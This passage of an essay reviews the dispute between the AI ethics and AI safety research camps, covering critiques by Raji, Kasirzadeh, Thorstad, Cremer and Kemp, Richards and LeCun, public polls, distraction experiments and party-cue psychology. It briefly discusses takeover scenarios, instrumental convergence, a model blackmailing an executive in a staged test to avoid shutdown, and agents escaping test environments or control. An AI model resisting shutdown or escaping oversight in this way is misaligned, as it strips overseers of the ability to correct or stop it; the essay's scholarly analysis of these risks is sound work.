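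The passages that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote mostly criticize ideas rather than the people who hold them. On the safety side, one paper objects to a proposed remedy, building moral machines, because people need machines to be "inherently stable and safe". Another says that philosophers' arguments against language models having beliefs "rest on a mistake". On the ethics side, one paper warns policymakers against "speculative fiction masquerading as expertise" and "self-aggrandizing concerns". The word "speculative" is about evidence, but "self-aggrandizing" is plainly about the people who raise the concerns.

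Some papers also discuss the interests of those making a claim. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote a 2022 paper that finds talk of AI's inevitability especially common among experts "bound to benefit from government support for AI uptake". By contrast, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, question the assumption that more computing power means more capability and so more potential harm, which anyone could dispute without knowing who holds it.

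The best example of an objection to content is *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, by Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022). Deborah Raji had earlier written a paper on documenting AI models with Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, so she already had ties to the ethics camp. She and her co-authors argue that people who discuss the dangers of AI usually assume that it works, when often it doesn't. In Michigan, the MIDAS system falsely flagged over 20,000 claims for unemployment benefit as fraud, and one of the people it accused had to file for bankruptcy. New York's transit authority reportedly went ahead with a facial recognition programme after a trial with an error rate of 100 per cent.

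Raji and colleagues collected 283 such cases from 2012 to 2021 and sorted the failures into four groups: attempts at tasks no system could do, such as inferring criminality from a face; mistakes in design or construction; breakdowns in use; and false or exaggerated claims by the seller. They point out that a product that doesn't work shouldn't be on the market, so nobody needs to weigh its benefits against its harms.

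They apply this argument to loss of control in a single paragraph. They argue that the fear of people giving a machine the wrong goal presumes an industry that can get AI to carry out any clearly stated goal, and they call such fears "extremely premature". They mention no funder, movement or motive in the paragraph.

Raji and colleagues make the same objection to their own side, that it takes for granted that AI works. Researchers who try to balance accuracy against fairness assume that the unfair model was accurate. Auditors of hiring software check whether it selects enough people from each protected group, but rarely whether it can pick good employees at all. People who study disinformation credit recommendation algorithms with a power over voters that the algorithms don't have. If Raji and colleagues had rejected the fear of runaway AI because of who holds it, they would have had no reason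 to find the same fault in work on fairness.

A weakness in their argument is that a machine that does something other than what its makers want is exactly what the safety camp fears. An agent that breaks out of its test environment is a product that doesn't work as intended, in Raji's terms, and a failure of control, in the safety camp's. The two terms describe different problems only if the machine is too incompetent to do large-scale damage, which was much easier to believe in 2022 than it is now.

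Raji and colleagues objected to the timing of the fear and called worries of this general kind "legitimate". Anyone who accepted their reasoning then should be more worried today, because AI systems have become far more capable. There are signs that the two sides can find common ground here. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) has a section on products that fail to work as people expect, and reprints a taxonomy of such failures that is apparently Raji's. She also co-authored the full report of January 2025, whose first author was Yoshua Bengio. The report has dozens of authors, so her co-authorship doesn't show what she thinks about extinction, but distrust of the safety camp evidently did not keep her from contributing.

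### Training, money and manners

Boundary-work would produce separate networks, because people who want to keep their rivals out of a field don't write papers with them. So would different training. A sociologist who interviews warehouse workers and an engineer who probes the inside of a language model would find it hard to write a paper together even if they were friends. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave open the question of whether some of the tension comes "less from normative disagreement" than from the disciplines that each field grew out of, which is close to the selection explanation. A paper that doesn't mention the other field doesn't settle the matter either, because the researcher may have wanted to deny that field recognition or may never have thought of it.

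The most hostile papers are more useful evidence, and they discuss much the same subjects as the friendliest ones. About 44 per cent of both the confrontational and the bridging papers deal with catastrophe or how people talk about it. So the subject alone doesn't determine whether a researcher attacks the other field or tries to work with it. With 32 papers in one group and 59 in the other, though, only a large difference would have shown up.

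Funding might explain the rest. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh write that private money, lobbying and geopolitical interests "may be the primary drivers of radical confrontation", but they didn't study these. The annotated dataset is public, so a researcher could start by comparing the funders listed in the confrontational and bridging papers. Neither team has an obvious stake in the answer. Roytburg and Miller paid for their own study, and the funders that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh name include Schmidt Sciences and a British research council. Kasirzadeh has also proposed a theory of existential risk that draws on both fields.

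Conference papers may also be a poor source of evidence about distrust. Reviewers are likely to object to disparaging remarks about someone's donors, so an author who rejects a warning because of its source has good reason to give a different argument in print. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh concede that their sample may miss discussions on social media and the safety community's forums.

Critics are blunter elsewhere. AI 2027 is a much-read scenario about the near future of AI. A discussion of it in Bender and Hanna's newsletter, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, calls it "dishonest or disguised fan fiction" and a deliberate attempt to influence policymakers. "Dishonest" is an accusation against its writers. Some academic work outside the two samples also focuses on interests. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes general intelligence as a fiction whose vagueness helps venture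 capitalists maximise their speculative gains.

But blunt language doesn't always mean an attack on the source. In a Scientific American essay, critics mock "AI doomers" for citing "junk science". They object that OpenAI won't let anyone see GPT-4's training data, so nobody can test the company's claim that the model solves problems it had not already seen. This is a complaint about evidence that a reviewer at any of the twelve conferences could have made.

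## Scholars whose views do not follow their camp

A person's camp does not always determine what they believe about AI risk. Deborah Raji has ties to the ethics camp but helped write a safety report whose first author was Yoshua Bengio. Other scholars worry about both discrimination and extinction. Some who worked at institutes close to effective altruism concluded that well-known arguments about AI at those institutes were weak. Some people who build AI reject the extinction warning without belonging to the ethics camp.

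### An existential catastrophe made of ordinary harms

Hinton told CNN that Gebru's concerns were less existentially serious than his. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh thinks such comparisons overlook one of the ways a civilisation can end. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls the usual scenario of AI catastrophe "decisive". In Bostrom's best-known example, a superintelligent machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible stops people from switching it off and takes the resources they need to live. Each computer it seizes makes it better at seizing the next, and nothing counteracts this process.

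In the "accumulative" scenario, many AI systems each do limited damage to some part of society. Damage to one part makes the other parts worse, and society gradually loses its ability to recover. Eventually a shock that it would once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs, the richest 0.1 per cent own over 70 per cent of the world's wealth, and deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible. Attackers then use AI to black out power grids on three continents, and financial markets, already unstable, collapse. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order, governments cannot coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

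| | Decisive | Accumulative |
|---|---|---|
| Where it starts | One superintelligent system | Many AI systems, each doing local damage |
| How it spreads | Through nearly every part of society | Through particular groups of institutions that then affect one another |
| How it develops | It accelerates in one direction | It builds up, with partial recoveries, until a shock sets off the collapse |
| What might prevent it | Central control of advanced AI, as with nuclear weapons | Many regulators who watch their own sectors and share data |

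One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity has survived. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more tightly connected, and points to COVID-19. The pandemic shows how quickly a local crisis can disrupt supply chains everywhere, but it is poor evidence that such damage is permanent, since most economies recovered within a few years. The scenario also relies on engineered pathogens and a huge cyberattack, which are not among the ethics camp's usual concerns. Kasirzadeh says researchers still need to test the idea with simulations, so for now it is a possible mechanism with no estimate of how likely it is.

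Still, anyone who accepts the mechanism does not need to choose between the camps, because a study of surveillance is then also a study of existential risk. In a footnote, Kasirzadeh suggests two reasons why the camps separated. First, existential risk researchers mostly thought about agents that pursue goals, while ethics researchers studied many other kinds of system. Second, leading voices on existential risk often held worldviews, such as longtermism, that some ethics researchers found problematic or irrelevant. The first reason fits the content explanation, and the second is closer to the source explanation.

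Bengio also takes both kinds of harm seriously, but he fears a decisive catastrophe. He had helped draw up the Montreal Declaration, a set of principles for responsible AI that covers privacy, fairness and democratic participation. In his May 2023 essay "How Rogue AIs May Arise", he argued that brains are biological machines, so people can probably build a machine that learns as well as a brain does. Such a machine, he argued, would soon overtake people, because computers can copy themselves and share what they learn almost instantly. If it also pursued goals that left out human welfare, it could do catastrophic harm.

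The last step applies only to machines that act on goals. Bengio has therefore proposed building AI that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own, and using it to check the actions of other systems. That would help only if companies agreed to this supervision or stopped building agents, which are now among their main products.

### A sceptic from an effective altruist institute

David Thorstad recounts in Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad* that he took a post in 2020 at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, which had close ties to effective altruism, and worked on longtermism because that was part of the job. His *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2022), published in the institute's own working paper series, attacked one of effective altruism's most influential arguments about AI.

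The singularity hypothesis holds that AI will learn to improve itself, each improvement will speed up the next, and machines will soon be orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Bostrom used it to argue that a single system could take over the world before anyone had time to react. In the version of his paper published in a philosophy journal, Thorstad (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may come close to the human level. He told Into AI Safety that he disliked most of the existing objections. He has some sympathy with the complaint that intelligence is hard to define, but he doesn't think it removes the worry, because a defender can replace "intelligence" with performance on a hundred different tests and make the same argument.

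He objects to the growth rates. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt:

- A claim this unusual needs unusually strong evidence.
- Good ideas get harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip rose eighteenfold.
- One slow step holds up the whole process. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but not the last tenth, the whole becomes at most ten times faster.
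- Energy, money and the size of atoms all set limits.
- Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in tasks such as chess, Go and weather prediction.

Rapid growth also tends to level off. A model published in 1960 projected that the world's population would become infinite in 2026, but now, near the end of that year, it is a little over eight billion.

The point about linear gains is weaker than it looks because it depends on the units. Chess ratings are built so that every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten, so a program whose rating rises linearly improves its odds exponentially.

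Rising difficulty is a better objection, but it doesn't rule out an explosion. In Bostrom's formula, the speed at which intelligence grows equals the effort applied divided by the difficulty of the next improvement. If effort grows as *I*<sup>a</sup> and difficulty as *I*<sup>b</sup>, where *I* is the level of intelligence, then intelligence grows at a speed proportional to *I*<sup>a−b</sup>. Growth is exponential if a−b is 1 and slower than exponential if it is less than 1. If a−b is more than 1, intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time.

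Bostrom assumed that effort rises in proportion to intelligence (a = 1) and that difficulty falls as intelligence rises (b = −1), so a − b is 2. Thorstad's evidence about chips suggests that difficulty rises, so b should be positive. But a smarter system might also run far more copies of itself. If that raised a to 2 and b were 0.5, a − b would be 1.5, which is still an explosion. Thorstad acknowledged in the interview that the research group Epoch AI and people at Open Philanthropy have built models whose results differ from his. The dispute is therefore over the size of a and b, which researchers can try to measure regardless of who funded the models.

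Thorstad also does not conclude that AI is safe. He argues that, if there is no singularity, people who fear extinction have to explain how one system could overpower its rivals when everyone has more time to react, how it could do more damage than all the world's nuclear weapons, and why anyone should act now. Those questions remain serious even if he is right about bottlenecks. AI already writes most of the code at leading companies. If coding were nine-tenths of the work of improving AI and took no time at all, the remaining tenth would still limit the companies to ten years of progress in one. That is far from infinite growth, but it would leave governments little time to prepare.

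He has his own priorities. He wants more money spent on problems such as poverty and complains that existential risk has drawn funding away from them. But he could have made that complaint without granting so much of his opponents' case, and his argument does not depend on their motives.

### Existential risk without the movement's philosophy

Zoe Cremer worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and Luke Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they call the study of global catastrophes vital but object to how their field does it. They describe its dominant method as a "techno-utopian approach" that combines transhumanism, a strong form of longtermism, and total utilitarianism, which aims for the largest sum of well-being.

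Cremer and Kemp first object to the definition of existential risk. Bostrom counts any permanent failure to reach full technological development as an existential catastrophe. A world in which people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major new technology therefore falls into the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study how likely extinction is separately from which futures are worth having, since people with very different values can agree that extinction would be bad.

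Their second complaint is about method. Climate scientists treat risk as a combination of the hazard, how exposed and vulnerable people are, and the effects the response itself might have. Existential risk researchers tend to list hazards and ask whether each could kill everyone. Cremer and Kemp think this favours speculative dangers such as AI, because nobody can rule out a danger whose mechanism is unspecified.

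Cremer and Kemp also found the proposed remedies odd. The philosopher Toby Ord ranked AI as the greatest existential risk of the century, but recommended research into safe general AI rather than a halt to its development. Yet researchers in the same field were willing to stop dangerous experiments in biology. Cremer and Kemp suspected that the researchers treated the two differently because AI is central to the techno-utopian future they wanted and experiments on pathogens are not. Cremer and Kemp also pointed out that countries had restrained a technology before, when a 1976 convention banned the hostile use of weather modification.

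The Future of Life Institute has since called for a pause and then a ban, so part of the safety camp has adopted the remedy Cremer and Kemp asked about. The book version (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) still lists an apparent belief that technology is inevitable among the field's faults.

Cremer and Kemp also name Musk, Buterin, Tallinn and Open Philanthropy as funders and call the field elitist. But they add that an unrepresentative philosophy may still be correct, and they cite the field's elitism to argue that the public should have a say in which risks are worth taking. Gebru and Torres criticise many of the same ideas and funders, but they conclude that the extinction warning should not decide what counts as safety, while Cremer and Kemp conclude that more kinds of people should study extinction. Distrust of the ideology therefore does not by itself lead a scholar to dismiss the subject.

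### Machine-learning researchers who reject the warning

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues wrote the best-known statement from this group, *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, in response to the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement of May 2023. They call extinction by a rogue superintelligence "extremely unlikely". One of them is a vice president at Google, and the other three belong to Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded.

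Their argument starts from biology. A species can wipe out another by competing with it for resources, hunting it, or changing its environment, and intelligence is not the deciding factor. Early land plants, for example, probably helped cause a mass extinction. They argue that AI doesn't currently threaten people in any of these ways. People supply its electricity and chips, so a superintelligence would have reason to keep them alive. It could do without them only if mines, power stations, chip factories and shipping all ran without human labour.

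Richards and colleagues treat each step towards such an economy as a "checkpoint" at which people would notice the danger and could intervene. Putting weapons of mass destruction under autonomous control would be another. They also compare the warning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss outweighs everything else, however improbable. They don't want research on existential risk to stop, but they don't think it deserves the same priority as pandemics or nuclear war.

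The checkpoints are useful because they specify what would make Richards and colleagues more worried. However, they only help if people stop at them, and a company that can save money by automating a factory will usually want to continue. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) argues that an AI without robots could also manipulate people into acting for it. Richards and colleagues considered this possibility and recommended teaching people to recognise manipulation, as companies already do with phishing emails. Such training would probably help against today's scams, but many people who have had it still fall for phishing.

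Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, rejects the warning even more firmly. In "Don't Fear the Terminator", a 2019 essay with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, he argued that people confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate. Humans want power because it helped their ancestors survive and reproduce in social groups, but nobody has to build that desire into a machine. LeCun also thinks that language models are the wrong design for human-level AI, and that engineers can keep a better design under control by giving it fixed objectives.

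Yann LeCun is not an ally of the ethics camp. In 2020 he argued publicly with Gebru about a program that turned blurred photographs of Black people into white faces. He blamed the training data, while she objected that biased data does not explain all the harms of machine learning. He also had a stake in the larger dispute, since he was then a leading scientist at Facebook, which later released its models openly and opposed restrictions on them.

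The usual reply to LeCun, known as instrumental convergence, is that a machine needs no evolved instincts to resist being switched off, because it can't achieve any goal once it is off. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that none of the leading defences of this idea proves a version strong enough to show that AI would disempower humanity. A weaker version may still be true. A model that blackmails an executive in a staged test to avoid a shutdown has not tried to rule the world, but LeCun's argument about evolution gives no reason to expect the blackmail.

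### How much a counterexample proves

These people show that a camp doesn't settle its members' beliefs, but it may still make some beliefs more likely. Suppose that 90 out of 100 ethics scholars and 20 out of 100 safety researchers rejected the extinction warning. Thirty people would then disagree with most of their camp, yet 90 of the 110 people who rejected the warning, or 82 per cent, would be ethics scholars.

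These scholars were chosen because they are exceptional, so their number doesn't show how common such views are. Fame also makes disagreement safer, since a Turing Award winner can anger many colleagues and still get funding. Cremer wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that she and Kemp had lost friends and collaborators in the dispute over "Democratising Risk", and that people had worried about losing funders. If dissent has such consequences, some researchers probably keep their doubts to themselves, and the published cases would then understate the disagreement inside each camp.

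Some ordinary researchers write about both subjects, as about half of the repeat authors in Roytburg and Miller's sample did, but writing about both does not show that a researcher is worried about both. Bristow and colleagues value people whose opinions cut across the camps because such people help each side to understand the other.

These cases are better evidence of why scholars hold their views than of how many depart from their camp. Bengio and three of the Noema essay's authors work in the same discipline and the same city, and are connected to the same institute. Yet Bengio disagrees with the other three about whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so neither their training nor their colleagues can have determined their views. This counts against both the source explanation and a simple version of the selection explanation.

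Häggström, who works mostly on the safety side, writes that critics in the ethics camp rarely explain why the arguments for existential risk fail, and that the explanations they do give tend to be unsound. He infers that their reasons may be psychological. That is an explanation by motive, like attributing the warnings to their funders. Critics may also say little because, like Thorstad, they think people who make an extraordinary claim have to prove it. Raji and colleagues did argue that the systems didn't work well enough, a reason anyone can check again as the systems improve.

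### Did the critics change their minds?

The criticism that AI doesn't work is a claim about what AI can do, and that has changed a great deal since 2022. AI agents now carry out long tasks without supervision, and companies have reported losing control of some of them. If critics were responding to what the warnings say rather than to who gives them, they should have revised the parts of their criticism that depended on AI's abilities.

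| Critic | 2023 | 2025 and 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor | The pause letter's dangers are science fiction and distract from real risks | Nobody has solved alignment, and strong general AI would not be a normal technology if it came soon | Some, on a condition |
| Margaret Mitchell | The letter's authors spread fear and hype | Nobody should build fully autonomous agents | Clear on control, but not on extinction |
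| Meredith Whittaker | The warning is a ghost story, and people can unplug the machines | Agents that can reach everything on a phone threaten security and privacy | An old concern applied to new systems |
| Emily Bender | The letter describes imaginary minds | AI tools have little in common with the machines of science fiction | None |

In "AI as Normal Technology" (April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor, the computer scientists behind the AI Snake Oil newsletter, compared AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the economy because organisations had to learn to use them. They expected AI to take similarly long, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and thought people could keep control with ordinary methods such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may access. On this view, an agent's attack on a code repository is a security failure, and the remedy is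 to give agents fewer permissions.

That November they published a joint text with people who wrote the scenario "AI 2027", which imagines superintelligence arriving within a few years. The two groups agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until somebody built strong general AI, and would stop being one if that happened soon. They also agreed that alignment was unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems, and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion. The "AI 2027" group made concessions too, accepting that strong general AI might not arrive this decade.

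Narayanan and Kapoor still expected slower progress than their co-authors, and they did not say they had been wrong. But they had moved the disagreement from whether the danger was science fiction to when a certain kind of machine might exist. Their co-authors included members of the camp whose warnings critics supposedly reject because of who makes them.

Mitchell's change is easier to see. In February 2025 she and three colleagues at Hugging Face argued that the more control people give an AI agent, the greater the risk to people, and that developers should not build agents that can write and run their own code without limits. As a warning, they cited a 1980 incident in which American computers falsely reported a Soviet missile attack and people checked other evidence before acting. This is an argument about loss of control, the safety camp's central concern. But she and her colleagues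 blamed the people who give the control away, as the reply to the pause letter had done two years earlier, and did not predict extinction.

Whittaker's case is less clear. In 2023 she called existential risk "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story", a remark Häggström quotes. In March 2025 she warned that an agent able to book a concert and tell a user's friends about it would need access to the user's browser, credit card, calendar and messages. She evidently thought agents could do enough to be dangerous, but she had been criticising surveillance by technology companies for years, and agents gave her a new example of it.

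Bender's comments on Sanders's panel in May 2026 showed that she had not changed her view. Better performance was unlikely to persuade her, because much of her objection is that a language model handles the form of language without understanding its meaning. In her view, a program could fix a thousand bugs and still understand nothing. That is a consistent position about content, but it leaves her with little to say about a program that does damage without understanding anything.

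Academic training may explain some of this pattern. Bender is a linguist, whereas Narayanan, Kapoor and Mitchell are computer scientists, who are more likely to judge a system by what it does. Four cases are far too few to establish this, and LeCun is a computer scientist who hasn't changed his view either. His claim that language models are a dead end has become harder to defend as agents built on them take over more of the programming at AI companies.

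The test also cannot show whether the RubyGems attack changed these critics' views, because the attack became public in September 2026, after every statement in the table. Bengio, by contrast, changed his mind early. He had expected human-level AI to take decades, but after ChatGPT appeared he thought it might take between five and twenty years. Gebru attributed the change to a conversation with Max Tegmark, while Bengio attributed it to seeing what the new systems could do. As agents improved, Narayanan, Kapoor and Mitchell all revised their views in the same direction.

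## Polls and experiments with people in neither camp

Narayanan, Mitchell and LeCun have taken public positions on AI risk and have reputations to protect. Most people have no stake in the dispute, and many have probably never heard of longtermism. If they reject the extinction warning for the same reasons as the ethics camp, people can find those reasons convincing without disliking effective altruists. Researchers can also run experiments on the public that change only who gives a message, which rarely happens in a real dispute.

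### Why some Americans reject the extinction statement

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises funders, found that 59 per cent of Americans agreed with the statement and 26 per cent disagreed.

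Academic critics had objected to such warnings from the start. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) appeared the day after the statement and pointed to more pressing dangers: the ongoing pandemic, the threat of nuclear war over Ukraine, and climate change, which the statement didn't mention. Two weeks earlier, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, had responded to Hinton's resignation by urging people to notice when "sci-fi is dressed up as science".

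To find out why ordinary people disagreed with the statement, Rethink Priorities showed it to a new sample of 1,101 Americans and asked them to explain their answers. Its *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the explanations of the 342 who disagreed. Each explanation could count under several headings. The last column of the table names a critic who has argued something similar.

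| Reason for disagreeing | Share of objectors | Similar argument from a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36.0% | *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | Richards and colleagues |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | Raji and colleagues |
| People will stay in control of AI | 8.8% | Whittaker |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% | No close match |
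| AI is not intelligent, conscious or independent enough | 5.0% | Bender |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | Mittelstadt and Wachter |
| AI has no body | 0.6% | No close match |

About half of the objectors said that other problems matter more, that AI is not a threat yet, or both. Rethink Priorities observed that these two reasons often came together. They did so in 7.9 per cent of the answers, but chance alone would produce 7.8 per cent, so the overlap doesn't suggest a single underlying argument. Many of these people did not rule out danger from AI. One thought AI was no large threat at present but that AI ethics was "definitely undervalued". Another, who denied the risk of extinction, was more afraid of governments using the technology on their own people.

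None of the themes concerned who had made the statement. The researchers listed even a theme that only two people had mentioned, so complaints about the signatories must have been very rare or absent. The closest published comment was that "these people watch a little too many sci fi movies", which doesn't mention the worriers' donors.

This is weaker evidence against the source explanation than it looks. Respondents saw a sentence without any debate about who wrote it, and people can't object to funding they don't know about. Someone who had just read Politico's stories about Open Philanthropy might have answered differently. Rethink Priorities also warns that people may not know why they hold a view and may make up a reason when asked. The sample came from an online panel and was not weighted to match the population.

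The answers show that people can arrive at most of the critics' main objections without knowing anything about the dispute. About three in ten people in this sample rejected the statement, and a scholar could reject it in the same way. Nearly a quarter of the objectors simply said that AI wouldn't cause extinction, which offers little argument but is still a judgement about the claim.

Younger objectors were much more likely than older ones to say that other problems mattered more (43.3 per cent against 27.8). Many of them probably had climate change in mind. The researchers found this difference while checking for many possible differences, so it needs confirming.

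The people who said "not yet" gave a reason that may no longer hold as AI improves. One recalled writing a school or college paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, "and here we are 39 years later". Another couldn't get Siri to take down a text message. If they meant what they said, AI's progress since 2023 should have changed some of their minds, and asking them again would show whether it had.

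### The distraction argument

Many academic critics add that the warning does harm by drawing attention away from what AI is already doing. Hanna and Bender made this argument in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, published in Scientific American. They listed wrongful arrests, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by management software, and said corporate research papers "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". As an example, they cited AI executives' meeting with President Biden in the summer of 2023, when the executives made what Hanna and Bender considered toothless voluntary commitments about the most significant risks.

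That June, Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* gave two more specific reasons. If AI looks all-powerful, countries will race to own it, which brings the companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. Talk of doomsday also lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute in New York, told Nature that letters from industry leaders were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert". She was accusing them of boundary-work, though she didn't use Gieryn's term.

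The argument depends on several causal claims, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out as premises and questions one by one. If investment in AI and talk of extinction both rose in 2023, ChatGPT could have caused the investment, which could then have caused the fear. Even if the fear did increase investment, more money for AI would not necessarily reduce attention to biased software, and might increase it because more people would be using the software.

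In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. They randomly assigned participants to read either nothing or five news headlines with short introductions, about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. To keep differences in tone from affecting the results, they had ChatGPT rewrite the headlines in the style of the New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be if they happened.

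The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings of *present* harms. If the headlines distracted people, the numbers should be negative.

| Experiment | Participants | AI can cause them (1–5 scale) | Likelihood (1–10) | Impact (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | +0.18 | Not measured | Not measured |
| May 2024 | 3,000 in the US and UK | Not measured | +0.36 | −0.42 |
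| June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | +0.12 | +0.07 | +0.11 |

Only one of the six changes is negative. That drop of 0.42 just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for testing many hypotheses, and the larger experiment in June did not reproduce it. The June result has a margin of error of roughly 0.3 either way, so it is hard to reconcile with a drop of more than about 0.2 on a ten-point scale. The only change that was clearly significant after the correction was the increase of 0.18 in February, when people who had read about extinction thought AI more capable of causing present harms. The headlines also raised the catastrophic ratings, as intended, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale.

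These results count against the idea that frightening people about the future makes them care less about the present. But participants could rate both extinction and wrongful arrests a nine, whereas a newspaper has to choose which stories to put on its front page. Participants also rated the impact of catastrophic outcomes about as highly as that of present harms, which is strange if they took the catastrophes literally. And everyone in the control group had already lived through a year of headlines about doomsday, so the experiments measured the effect of seeing five more headlines.

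In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. But the critics were mostly worried about institutions. A Senate committee has time for a limited number of hearings, and a foundation can't give the same money to two projects. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

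There is some evidence about lawmakers, but it is hard to interpret. *Big bang, low bar* recounts how the question of existential risk had reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament by late 2023. Biden's executive order that October nevertheless dealt with discrimination, privacy and workers as well as biological weapons. The fear of catastrophe may have helped to get the whole order written, or it may have weakened the sections on discrimination. Comparing hearings and grants before and after 2023 wouldn't settle this, because ChatGPT changed priorities at about the same time.

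Bender was still making the argument three years later. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports that she described the companies as saying "look over here" while they damage the environment and exploit workers. Hoes and Gilardi did not test whether companies use warnings to escape regulation, so she had no reason to give up that part of the argument, and repeating it doesn't show that she is unmoved by evidence.

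### Changing the speaker and keeping the claim

Political psychologists have studied for decades how much the speaker matters. In the best-known experiments, published in *Party Over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen asked students with strong political views to read a news report about a welfare proposal. In one version, a family with one child got almost $800 a month, with medical insurance, food stamps and college tuition. In the other it got $250, with few extras and a lifetime limit of a year and a half. Cohen told half the students that Democrats supported the proposal and half that Republicans did.

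Party support affected people's ratings far more than the size of the benefits did. On a scale from 1 to 7, liberals gave proposals an average of 5.46 if Democrats supported them and 3.15 if Democrats opposed them, whether the benefits were generous or not. Conservatives followed the Republicans just as closely. When Cohen left the parties out in a second experiment, liberals preferred the generous plan, as one would expect.

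The reports also quoted politicians' arguments, which changed along with the parties and may have caused part of the effect. Cohen therefore ran another test with 29 liberals, some of whom read that Democrats opposed the generous plan but saw no quotations. Support fell from 5.20 to 4.07. The party label alone evidently had a large effect, though the sample was tiny.

Cohen also asked the students what had influenced them. They ranked the details of the proposal and their own philosophy of government near the top and what Democrats or Republicans believed last, but they thought other people followed their party, especially their opponents. This makes it harder to infer critics' motives from what they write, including from a count of the objections in the reply to the 2023 pause letter. A scholar could sincerely give reasons about content and still have reacted to the Future of Life Institute's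 name. The finding also weakens the accusation that critics are following their camp, since people readily believe this of their opponents.

Cohen also found, unexpectedly, that each party was more persuasive when it took a position people didn't expect from it, such as Republicans supporting a generous plan. By analogy, a warning about extinction should carry more weight with ethics scholars when it comes from Bernie Sanders than when it comes from an effective altruist. It didn't with Bender and Hanna, but the comparison is imperfect because Sanders is a politician they liked, not a leader of their own field.

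Students' reactions to parties are doubtful evidence of how professors react to AI. Cohen expected labels to matter most when the proposal is ambiguous and the group's opinion is relevant to it, and the extinction warning meets both conditions. Many experiments, perhaps hundreds (Tappin and Hewitt, 2021, *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment*), have since repeated the basic result, but the size of the effect varies a great deal.

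Information seems to account for some of the variation. Tappin and McKay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, ran two large experiments and found that people relied less on party labels when they had details of the policy. Getting people to think harder made no measurable difference. This suggests that reading the safety literature may protect scholars from bias better than trusting their own care and intelligence. However, NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) points out that some people may use the details only to work out which side a policy belongs to. An ethics scholar who comes across the phrase "instrumental convergence" may likewise treat it more as a sign of the speaker's camp than as a claim about machines.

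Advocacy groups may be a closer comparison than political parties, because few people grow up loyal or opposed to the Future of Life Institute. Earlier experiments found that such groups influence opinion, but they did not separate the effect of a group's name from that of its argument, as *How interest groups influence public opinion* explains. An experiment that did separate them found that the argument mattered more.

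What a speaker claims can also affect whether people trust him. In a 2011 experiment, the legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues presented supposed experts and varied the position each one took. They compared people who value equality and solidarity with people who value hierarchy and individual freedom. According to The Journalist's Resource, 88 per cent of the first group considered an expert trustworthy and knowledgeable if he said global warming was a high risk, while 86 per cent of the second group did if he said it was a low risk. When an expert called concealed handguns very dangerous, 80 per cent of the first group but only 23 per cent of the second accepted him as an expert.

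Whittaker's harsh words about Hinton and Sacks's about Anthropic could have arisen this way, with each critic first rejecting the warning and then thinking less of the speaker because of it.

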